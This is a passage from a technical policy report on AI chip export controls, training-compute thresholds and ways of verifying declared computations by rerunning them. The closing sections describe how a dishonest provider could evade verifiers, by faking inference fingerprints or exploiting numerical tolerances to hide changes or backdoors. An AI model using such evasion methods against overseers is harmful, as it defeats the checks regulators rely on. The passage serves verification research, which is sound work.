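BIS's first rule, in October 2022, used a score much like today's TPP, with the same threshold of 4,800. But it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A chip with slow connections should be much less useful for large training runs.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose connections ran at 400 gigabytes per second. BIS later concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s with software adapted to their slow connections, which supports that conclusion.

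In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection limit and introduced performance density. By then it had received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation. Others wanted more time to prepare for new rules, but BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have allowed Chinese buyers to stockpile equipment. Chip companies can redesign a product within months, so BIS has to give exporters enough time to understand a new threshold without giving buyers too much time to stock up.

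The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit the 2023 limits, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. But its memory bandwidth is higher, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350 for the main version of the H100. This makes the H20 much better at running finished models than you would expect from its TPP.

BIS put controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, but they apply mainly to memory sold separately. They don't cover memory in the same package as a processor if the package's main function is processing, as it is in the H20. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was below the published thresholds. The government later reversed that decision.

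### Limits that a factory can check

TPP is hard to use at the factory. A company such as TSMC makes chips that other companies have designed, and it may have to rely on the designers to report how fast the chips are. Contracts can prevent the factory from examining the design files, and even with the files, working out a chip's performance can be difficult. BIS concluded in January 2025 that some designers might misreport their chips' performance to get around the rules.

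BIS therefore added measures that factories can check themselves. If a factory makes a logic chip with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a. One way to overcome the presumption is to show that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS had previously used 50 billion transistors, together with high-bandwidth memory, as a warning sign, but found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance threshold.

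The factory can estimate the number of transistors from the size of the die:

transistor count ≈ transistors per mm² × die area in mm²

With a process that fits 100 million transistors into each square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres would have at most about 25 billion transistors and pass the test. The real number is usually lower, because designers rarely fill a die completely. A factory can therefore trust an estimate below the limit. If the estimate is above the limit, the factory can use design software to get a more accurate count.

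For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the rule raises the limit to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, with no separate figure for 2028. These scheduled increases are unusual, as the TPP thresholds stay the same until BIS changes them. They make sense because ordinary processors gain transistors over time, so a fixed limit would cover more of them every year.

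The number of transistors is an even rougher guide to AI performance than TPP, because a large laptop processor can have more than 30 billion. BIS dealt with this partly by listing 33 approved chip designers, including Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm, whose chips don't face the presumption. It also accepted many designers from Taiwan and allied countries as "authorized", as long as the factories reported their orders.

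The November 2026 rule narrowed these exceptions. A separate article in the National Law Review (2026) explains that factories and packaging companies can no longer rely on a transistor count to clear chips by designers from certain countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorized, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually. For these companies, being on BIS's list matters more than any measurement of the chip.

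### The 2026 limit for sales to China

In January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided to consider H200 sales to China, it needed limits that would allow that chip but exclude Blackwell. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. BIS considers licence applications individually for chips below both limits and normally refuses them for more powerful chips.

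| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The rule gives the H200 and MI325X as examples, and its limits fit them closely. The TPP limit is only 0.4% above the MI325X's score. As with the A100 in 2022, BIS appears to have set its limits around products already on the market. This time it aimed to allow their sale.

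Adding a memory bandwidth limit was an improvement, because high bandwidth made the H20 more useful than its TPP indicated. A future chip with modest arithmetic performance and very fast memory would no longer qualify for individual review just because its TPP was low. But the limit only affects how BIS reviews an application, and doesn't bring a chip under the controls if its TPP and density are too low for 3A090.

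The new policy also requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory must confirm the TPP, the memory bandwidth and capacity, and the speed of connections to other chips. The exporter must explain any changes to the chip's specifications since launch. Earlier versions of the test relied much more on the manufacturer's claims.

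But measuring TPP takes good software. Even FlashAttention-4 reached only 71% of the B200's peak. If a laboratory ran a similar kernel on a chip with a true TPP of 28,000 and also got 71%, it would measure 19,880 and could wrongly conclude that the chip was below the limit. A simple matrix multiplication would come closer to the peak than attention does, but a poor kernel could still make a fast chip look slow, so the laboratory would also have to check the clock speed and the number of arithmetic units.

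The rule limits the quantity of chips as well as their quality, capping shipments to China at half of US shipments. But the cap grows with American sales, so a chip that sells well in the US could still reach China in large numbers.

### The limit on rented computing power

BIS's remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, applies its limit of 12 million TPP to whole data centres. The limit covers access by Chinese companies and by companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS adds up the TPP of the chips these companies can use at one site or across linked sites that work as a single system.

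National Law Review's estimates show how many chips it takes to exceed the limit:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

VOA's comparison with about 330 advanced chips matches the B200. The H100 and H200 count equally, although the H200 has much faster memory and can generate text more quickly. BIS considered memory bandwidth in January but left it out of the limit for rented chips.

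A data centre that installs the newer B300 instead of the B200 will reach the limit with less 16-bit computing power, because the B300's extra TPP comes from 4-bit operations. For 16-bit training, 223 B300s have about two thirds of the arithmetic speed of 334 B200s.

The limit of 12 million TPP is small compared with the computing power used in a large training run. Reflection AI used about 10,500 GB300s, with a total TPP of about 567 million, for four weeks. At the limit, the same work would take about 47 times as long, or more than three and a half years. The limit would still allow enough computing power to refine a finished model or to run one for many customers.

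A comparison with the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations gives a similar picture. With 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP is equal to a peak of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second:

- at 20% utilisation, reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 772 days;
- at 40% utilisation, it would take about 386 days.

Better software could therefore save more than a year without changing the TPP at all.

The limit is also stricter than the one in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now withdrawn. That rule would have let a customer buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The old allowance covered chips that a customer bought, whereas the new limit covers the computing power that Chinese companies can use at a data centre, whoever owns the chips.

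The new limit counts the chips' capacity, not the operations they perform, so BIS can apply it without knowing how heavily the chips are used. But BIS does need to know who is using them. Exporters must obtain information about a data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. The rule can also apply when a customer from an unrestricted country trains a model on behalf of a Chinese company.

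These duties continue after the sale. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents most of them to a Chinese company. If the total exceeds the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its permission. WilmerHale notes that this duty applies to anyone who has the chips, even a data centre operator that had no part in importing them.

According to National Law Review, the rule doesn't apply to data centres in the US, because chips installed there have never been exported. The 12 million TPP limit applies separately to each data centre or linked group, so it doesn't cap the total computing power that Chinese companies can rent around the world.

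### The exemption for recommender systems

The remote-access rule exempts commercial recommender systems. The definition, which Holland & Knight quotes, covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The suggestions must draw on information such as customers' behaviour or past purchases. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify.

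This exemption depends on the program rather than the chip. A thousand H100s have the same TPP whether they recommend videos on a social network or train a language model, but only the second use would need a licence. A data centre operator can't distinguish the two uses by reading an invoice or a datasheet.

Modern recommender systems also make the distinction harder to apply, because many use the same matrix operations as language models and some have a similar design. An online shop might start with a system that ranks products and later add a feature that writes their descriptions. The system would then lose its exemption because it generated content, even though it ran on the same chips.

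To check the exemption independently, an inspector would have to identify the workload from measurements such as power use and chip activity. The word "exclusively" makes this harder, because the inspector would have to rule out every other use, including a short training job at night. For now, enforcement will depend mostly on what exporters and data centres report.

### What better software does to a permitted chip

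Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that controls on hardware are futile. One of their main examples is Hunyuan-Large, a language model from the Chinese company Tencent, which they say ran on H20s. In their view, more efficient software and model designs let Chinese developers do advanced work on permitted chips, which has eroded the advantage the US hoped to gain from its controls. BIS can respond by lowering the threshold, but developers will then learn to get more out of the chips it still allows.

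The evidence on kernels and utilisation supports part of this argument. AMD's hundredfold speed-up of DeepSeek V4 Pro was an extreme case, but an ordinary improvement in utilisation from 20% to 40% doubles the useful work each chip does. Software gains like these don't change a chip's TPP or performance density, so thresholds based on those measures can't account for them.

The main objection is that the total number of chips still matters. At equal utilisation, it takes about 6.7 H20s to match the 16-bit arithmetic of one H100. If better software doubled the H20s' utilisation, it would still take more than three. On McGuire's estimates, doubling the useful work of each Huawei chip would raise the company's 2026 output from about 4% of Nvidia's to only about 8%.

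American companies can use many of the same improvements. If a better training method doubles the useful work of every chip, Chinese developers and their competitors can both do twice as much as before. These shared gains do little harm if the US wants the controls to keep it ahead, but they matter more if it wants to prevent China from ever building a model with a particular dangerous ability. Each gain brings that model closer, even if the US lead stays the same.

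The objection supports limiting the supply of chips more than it supports setting a threshold for each one. While the H20 was below every threshold, Nvidia could in principle sell China any number of H20s without a licence. A million H20s have a total TPP of about 2.4 billion, as much as 150,000 H100s. *Whack-a-Chip* is therefore most convincing as a criticism of thresholds for individual chips. Its broader claim that hardware controls are futile goes too far, because better software can't fully make up for a severe shortage of chips.

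### Naming chips, scoring them or adding them up

BIS can also name particular chips instead of using a formula. In guidance issued in May 2025, it warned against using China's advanced chips and named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The guidance is probably still in effect, since National Law Review doesn't mention it in its account of the measures BIS withdrew in November 2026.

The guidance was based on a probable breach of US export rules in the chips' design or production, not just on their speed. A performance score can't show whether a chip has this kind of history, but a list of names goes out of date quickly. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 isn't one of the three models the guidance names, so a company that wants to use it has to work out for itself whether the same warning applies.

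The three approaches have different strengths under the tests of coverage, detection and action:

| Approach | Coverage | Detection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming chips | Very clear for the models on the list, but each new model needs a decision | Easy if an inspector can see the chip or an honest invoice | Strong against companies that need American goods, weak against others |
| Scoring chips | Clear from the datasheet, but new formats can change the score | Good before export, especially with laboratory tests | Strong before the sale, when BIS can refuse a licence |
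| Adding up computing power | A clear number, but it can be hard to say which sites are linked and who benefits | Depends heavily on the data centre's customer records | BIS can refuse more chips, but its authority over computing services is uncertain |

Scores work best for sales of new chips by companies that obey US law. Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications, needs licences and has a lot to lose by breaking the rules. Its redesigned chips followed the rules as written, so the problem was where BIS had set its limits. BIS could fix that by changing the limits or adding another measure, as it did with memory bandwidth.

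Limits on total computing power are better suited to rented computing, and they are less sensitive to the design of any one chip. A company that replaces 700 H100s with B200s can't gain extra room under the limit, because each B200 counts for more. Software still affects how much work the company can do within the limit. BIS could lower the limit as software improves, but it would first have to measure that improvement, which happens at different rates for different kinds of work.

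BIS combines the approaches. For sales to China, it sets a maximum score, names two chips as examples and limits the total quantity. For some sales to American-owned companies in Southeast Asia and Brazil, the November rule requires monthly reports with the product name, the TPP and the number of chips. BIS can use those figures to recalculate old totals if it later changes the formula, but not to determine how well anyone's software uses the chips.

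## Counting the computation a training run used

An export score measures what a chip could do in a second, while a compute threshold depends on the total number of operations used to train a model, which isn't on any datasheet. A developer can calculate that total from the model's design or estimate it from the chips used. The software stack barely affects the calculation from the design, but it strongly affects the estimate from the chips because it changes utilisation, the share of the chips' peak performance that the run achieves.

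### The thresholds

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10²³ (indicative) | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the duties for general-purpose models did not change. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). California's law applies to any developer of a model above its threshold and places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy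 Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Such a company has to compare its own count with the original developer's, which may come from a different vendor's chips.

### Counting from the model's design

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods in an annex. They are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. For many large language models, the European Commission (2025) gives this approximation:

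C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute in FLOP is C = 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass uses two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, uses about four. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

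The formula gives the same count whatever chip or kernel the developer uses, although training takes longer with poor software.

The formula is meant for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. Suppose such a model has 700 billion parameters, uses 40 billion for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if we count only the 40 billion, well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and 6.3 × 10²⁵ if we count all 700 billion, well above it. The smaller figure is much closer to the computation the chips perform.

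The formula also leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. A footnote in the guidelines gives the wrong test for when this part is negligible. It requires the model to have far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. For a context of 32,768 tokens, that is about 2,700 parameters, and every modern language model has vastly more. The 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, which the Commission cites for the formula, instead compares the context with the width of the model's internal vectors. With the same context and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the missing part would be about 32,768 / (12 × 4,096), or two thirds, of the formula's count. Developers usually do most of their training on shorter texts, so the error for a whole run should be smaller.

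### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts with the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate of each chip and U the average utilisation. 10,000 H100s running for 60 days (5,184,000 seconds) at their 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second could perform about 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | EU systemic-risk threshold |
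|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| 20% | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | Just above |
| 15% | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | Below |

The same chips, running for the same time, can land above or below the threshold depending on the software. They reach it at 19.5% utilisation, very close to the average that Pedersen and colleagues found on a group of Nvidia's own clusters. But bad software doesn't help a developer get a given model under the threshold, because a cluster at 15% utilisation trains a smaller model, or uses less data, than it would at 40% in the same time.

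The Commission based its 10²³ FLOP threshold partly on estimates for eight existing models. For two of them, it used the hardware method and had to guess at utilisation, which it assumed was 50%. One was an image model that took 200,000 hours on A100 chips, which gives about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. At 20% utilisation, the estimate would have been 4.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than half the threshold.

### What an outsider can work out

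A verifier who knows only the number and type of chips and the dates of a training run can calculate an upper limit on its computation by assuming 100% utilisation, and so rule out any larger run. For example, fewer than about 1,950 H100s can't reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days using 16-bit arithmetic, however good their software is.

For larger clusters, the verifier has to estimate utilisation. On Nvidia's mature stack, a range of 20% to 50% is reasonable for a large training run, which puts the 60-day example between 1.0 and 2.6 × 10²⁵. The estimate is much less certain on a new stack. Huawei reported 30% and 50% for its own carefully tuned Ascend runs, but a customer with missing or slow kernels could do far worse. If the verifier could only narrow utilisation to between 5% and 50%, the estimate would run from 0.26 to 2.6 × 10²⁵. The 5% is illustrative, because developers rarely publish figures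 for runs that went badly.

Cloud companies already hold some of the necessary information. Ansari notes that their billing records show the type of chip and the hours each customer used, and cites a proposal for providers to trigger a warning when a customer's total reaches a set fraction of a threshold. A training run of 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit formats needs at least 2.8 million H100-hours at full utilisation, 7 million at 40% and about 19 million at 15%. A warning at 2.8 million would flag every such run on a single provider's H100s, but also many smaller ones. A customer could avoid it by splitting the work between providers, and the records don't cover chips that a developer owns.

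The upper limit also depends on the number format. An H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so assuming 8-bit arithmetic raises the limit for the 60-day example to about 1.03 × 10²⁶, just above California's threshold. The gap is wider on newer chips. For Reflection AI's four weeks on about 10,500 GB300s, the B300's peak rates give an upper limit of 5.7 × 10²⁵ in 16-bit arithmetic but 3.4 × 10²⁶ in 4-bit. A verifier who couldn't tell which format the developer used would have to allow for the higher limit.

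### Number formats

The European Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a 4-bit operation is one FLOP. The export rules instead weight operations by bit length.

Counting all operations equally makes more sense for a rule about models than weighting them by bit length. If the EU used weighting, a developer could cut its count by three quarters by training the same model on the same data in 4-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic. That would be an easy way to get under the threshold, provided that 4-bit training worked nearly as well. With equal counting, switching to 4-bit would reduce the chip-hours needed but leave the count unchanged.

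The rules are less clear about integer operations. Many AI chips can multiply matrices of integers as well as floating-point numbers. California's law counts "integer or floating-point operations", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), while the EU threshold refers only to floating-point ones. A developer that did part of its training with integers could therefore argue that this part doesn't count in the EU, though not in California. The argument would probably fail, because the Commission's general rule is to include all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities.

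The guidelines don't specify which number format's peak rate belongs in the hardware formula. The choice doesn't affect the count if the developer measures utilisation against the same peak. A chip that achieves 396 trillion operations per second is running at 40% of its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion, or 20% of its 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion. But a developer who combined the 8-bit peak with the 40% figure would double the count.

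Estimates can also be wrong when a run uses two kinds of chip. The Commission suggests averaging their peak rates, weighted by the number of each. Suppose half the chips have a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second and run at 40% of it, while the other half have a peak of 300 trillion and run at 20%. The true average speed is 230 trillion, but multiplying the average peak by the average utilisation gives 195 trillion, about 15% too low. A developer who uses chips with a mature software stack alongside chips with a new one should count each group separately.

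### Sparsity and repeated work

The guidelines don't specify whether a developer should use a chip's normal peak rate or its higher peak rate for sparse matrices. On many Nvidia chips, the sparse rate is twice the normal one because the chip skips multiplications by zero. It is also unclear whether the skipped multiplications should count, since they are part of the model's design but the chip never performs them.

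The European Commission's guidelines are clearer about recomputation, which means calculating a result again instead of storing it. Developers may leave it out of the count. During training, chips normally store intermediate results, called activations, from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. If memory is short, the software can discard them and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter and token to the usual six, so the chips do a third more arithmetic. FlashAttention does this on a smaller scale by recalculating attention scores in the backward pass.

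A developer who takes utilisation from the chip's activity counters therefore has to correct it for recomputation. If the counters show 40% and the software repeats the whole forward pass, only 30% of the peak is going into countable work. The total in the 60-day example falls from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips with less memory tend to need more recomputation, so two developers could train the same model on different hardware and get quite different counter totals.

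Profilers, the tools that measure what a program does, also differ in how they count operations. Some count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while others count it as two, as the Commission's formula does, which doubles the total. Some calculate operations from the sizes of the matrices, while others read the chip's counters, which include wasted work. For example, a kernel that processes a matrix in tiles of 128 rows needs two tiles for 130 rows, and may do almost twice the necessary arithmetic. A formula based on matrix sizes would exclude this waste, which makes it better suited to a threshold. But formulas can also be badly wrong, as in the Nvidia job whose reported utilisation was about twice what the counters showed.

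A developer can avoid most of these problems by calculating the computation from the model's design and the number of training tokens, then using the hardware figure as a check. An outsider often can't, because the developer may keep those details secret.

### What goes into the total

The European Commission counts the computation used for the main training run, for fine-tuning, and for generating synthetic training data that are not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of separate reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

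California also counts computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick explains, but its definition doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer could therefore have different totals for the same model under EU and California rules.

Generating data is inference, so it usually runs at lower utilisation than training and may happen on another vendor's chips. A developer who applied one utilisation figure to the whole project could considerably overstate the computation used to generate data. The developer can also calculate this from the model's design, counting about two operations per parameter for each token because inference has no backward pass.

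EU providers may choose any method, as long as they believe their estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer whose true total was 1.25 × 10²⁵ could therefore report 0.98 × 10²⁵, but only if that was its honest best estimate. A count from the model's design should fall well within the margin, but a hardware count on an unfamiliar software stack may not, because a wrong guess about utilisation could easily double the result.

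Providers must also document their method and assumptions, which the Commission can ask to see. It sent its first binding requests for information to model providers on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Those requests covered safety and security, copyright, and training data. A request about training compute could expose a mismatched peak rate or a missing stage of training, but it would be much less useful against a developer who invented the utilisation figure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* makes the general point that self-reporting can't replace outside verification. Counters built into the chip could help only if the verifier had reason to trust them.

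### Whether the count is worth having

Even a perfect count may be a poor guide to what a model can do. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* argues that an efficient design could develop more dangerous abilities with less computation than an inefficient one just above the threshold. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would no longer trigger the presumption.

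The threshold also catches more models that are no longer near the frontier. Ansari notes that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, a factor of 16 in two years, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. Digital Magazin reports an Austrian regulator's estimate that training Meta's Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Raising the threshold would exempt models like this one, but it would worsen the problem of small, capable models falling below it.

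Better kernels weaken a limit on chips by getting more operations out of each chip, but a compute threshold counts those extra operations. A developer that doubles its utilisation on the same chips reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in half the time. Only better algorithms, data or model design produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

The usual reply to the objection is that the threshold is only a first filter. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the guidelines describe training compute as an "imperfect proxy", but the most suitable one at present. In the EU, crossing the threshold creates a presumption. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can contest the presumption at the same time by arguing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and says it must adjust the number when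 technology requires it. California is less flexible. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covered, and asked for annual recommendations to the Legislature instead.

This reply works well for models above the compute threshold. The developer of a harmless model that crosses it has to do some paperwork, and the Commission can examine the model early, before anyone has agreed on how to test for dangerous abilities. The reply works less well for models below the threshold, because their developers don't have to notify the Commission. It would have to learn about a dangerous one in some other way, such as an alert from its scientific panel.

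Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, makes such cases more likely. The guidelines let a developer leave out the computation that trained the larger model, so the smaller model can gain many of the larger one's abilities while its counted computation stays modest. To designate the smaller model as posing systemic risk, the Commission would have to rely on other criteria. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), summarising a report on an internal note, lists a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities. According to the same summary, the Commission had moved further legislation on the systemic-risk criteria down its list.

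## Checking a computation by running it again

A verifier can check a developer's account of a training run by rerunning a sample of the computations the developer declared and comparing the results. The comparison is difficult because two chips that both work correctly can give answers to the same calculation that differ in the last few digits, since their software arranges the arithmetic differently.

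### What the verifier repeats

During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and any other data needed to resume the run. The developer also records a hash of each checkpoint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. To check a training step, the verifier loads the model's state from before that step, processes the same examples in the same order, and compares the hash of the result with the developer's.

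For inference, the developer declares the model, the prompt, the settings and the output. The verifier can feed the prompt and the output to the model as a single text and see which token the model would have chosen at each position, instead of generating the output again one token at a time. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that this often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as ordinary generation.

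A random sample catches widespread cheating but easily misses a small change. Suppose a run has 80,000 steps and the developer misreported 800 of them. A verifier who checks 300 steps has a 95% chance of picking at least one false step. If the developer misreported only ten, the chance is less than 4%.

Rerunning a computation checks only the work that a developer declares, so it can't uncover a secret training run. The verifier also needs the model's weights, and the training data if it is checking a training run. Weights and data are both among a developer's most valuable secrets.

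### Why correct chips disagree

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. Imagine one that keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101, because 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format using the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the two large numbers first gives a total of 1. Adding 1 to −65,504 first gives a total of 0, because the format can't represent −65,503, which rounds to −65,504.

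Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication can be a sum of thousands of products, and several parts of the software and hardware affect how a chip adds them up. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured some of these effects on three Nvidia chips, the A100, L40S and H100:

- Order of summation. A GPU often divides a long sum among groups of threads. If each group adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, the order can change from run to run. In 15 of 18 test cases, 50 runs of such a kernel on the same GPU gave 50 different results.
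- Tile sizes. Programmers often choose the size and number of the pieces to suit the chip. One common rule divided the same sum into two pieces on the A100, eight on the L40S and 16 on the H100, because the chips have different numbers of multiprocessors.
- Library choices. Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, selects different kernels for different chips. None of seven test multiplications gave identical results on all three.
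- Rounding inside the Tensor Cores. Nvidia doesn't document it. Badash and colleagues found that an Ampere Tensor Core adds the first eight products to the running total and then the next eight, while a Hopper one adds all 16 at once and keeps an extra bit.

Other requests on a server can also affect the result, because the server processes several together and the size of the group can change the order in which numbers are added. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, sent to one model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs.

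These errors are tiny, but a language model can magnify them. It chooses each token by comparing scores, and when the top two are almost tied, a rounding error can change the choice, so the rest of the text continues from a different token. Cooper and colleagues found that, with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, at least two of the three GPUs produced different text for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test. On average, the texts first differed after 65 to 208 tokens.

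A verifier who required identical text would reject a lot of honest work, even if everyone used Nvidia chips. Differences in output between chip models may help identify which model did a calculation, but they make the calculation harder to check.

### Accepting small differences

One solution is to decide how much disagreement is normal and treat anything larger as suspicious. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for checking inference. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest numbers in the model's final internal vector. The verifier recalculates the vector and compares its values with the recorded ones.

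TOPLOC uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. In honest reruns of 2,000 prompts, the exponent, which sets a number's scale, matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest numbers, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096. The verifier accepts a 16-bit result if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the remaining digits are close enough on average. The provider stores the numbers and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space the full vectors would need.

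In tests on three fairly small models, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or number format and rejected no honest results. It also worked across different GPU types, attention kernels and ways of dividing a model among GPUs. The tests did not cover TPUs or Ascends, whose errors could be larger, so a verifier would have to measure honest reruns on those chips before trusting the same error limits.

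Karvonen and colleagues point out two weaknesses in TOPLOC. Its limits are too loose for it to detect some small changes, such as quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers in a shorter format. It also can't show that the model wrote the text. A dishonest provider could write any answer, feed it through the right model and record a valid fingerprint.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of each token. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the provider and the verifier first agree on a seed that makes both of them generate the same random numbers. Each possible token i then gets the score

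zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's own score for the token, gᵢ is the random number and T is the temperature, a setting for how much randomness to allow. The token with the highest z wins. The verifier recalculates the scores and works out

δ = z of the verifier's top token − z of the provider's token

δ is the verifier's score for the token it would have chosen minus its score for the token the provider chose, so it is zero when the two tokens match. Suppose the verifier calculates a score of 14.02 for "large" and 14.01 for "big", and the provider's output has "big". The δ of 0.01 could easily be a rounding error. If "big" had scored only 9, rounding would be a very unlikely explanation. One token is weak evidence, so the verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs on hardware it trusts.

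In these tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR could distinguish a model from a 4-bit quantised version within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a random sample from the altered model looks more suspicious than one from the unaltered model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values instead and needs only two tokens, but it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

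Token-DiFR adds no work for the provider beyond using the agreed seed, but its sensitivity depends on how many kinds of chip the verifier accepts. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues treated two Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H200, as honest hardware. This widened the range of normal results and made it harder to notice that a provider had raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. To include an AMD or Huawei chip, the verifier would need honest runs from a trusted machine of that type, and the normal range would probably widen again. A separate range for each chip would avoid the widening, but only if the verifier knew which chip ran the computation.

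Any tolerance also gives a dishonest developer some room to hide changes. Badash and colleagues warn that nobody has shown such tolerances to be safe against someone who deliberately exploits them. This is a bigger problem for training than for inference, because a few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Statistical checks are therefore best suited to finding out whether a company is running the model it claims.

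### Fixing the order of operations

A stricter approach is to make every chip do the arithmetic the same way. Many frameworks have a "deterministic mode", but it only makes results repeatable on the same machine. Checking a run on different hardware requires bitwise reproducibility, meaning the result is the same to the last bit on every chip.

The company Gensyn built a library for this called RepOps, which Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, introduced as part of a system for settling disputes. In Verde, a client gives the same training job to two companies. If they return different models, a referee finds out who is wrong:

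1. Both companies send hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
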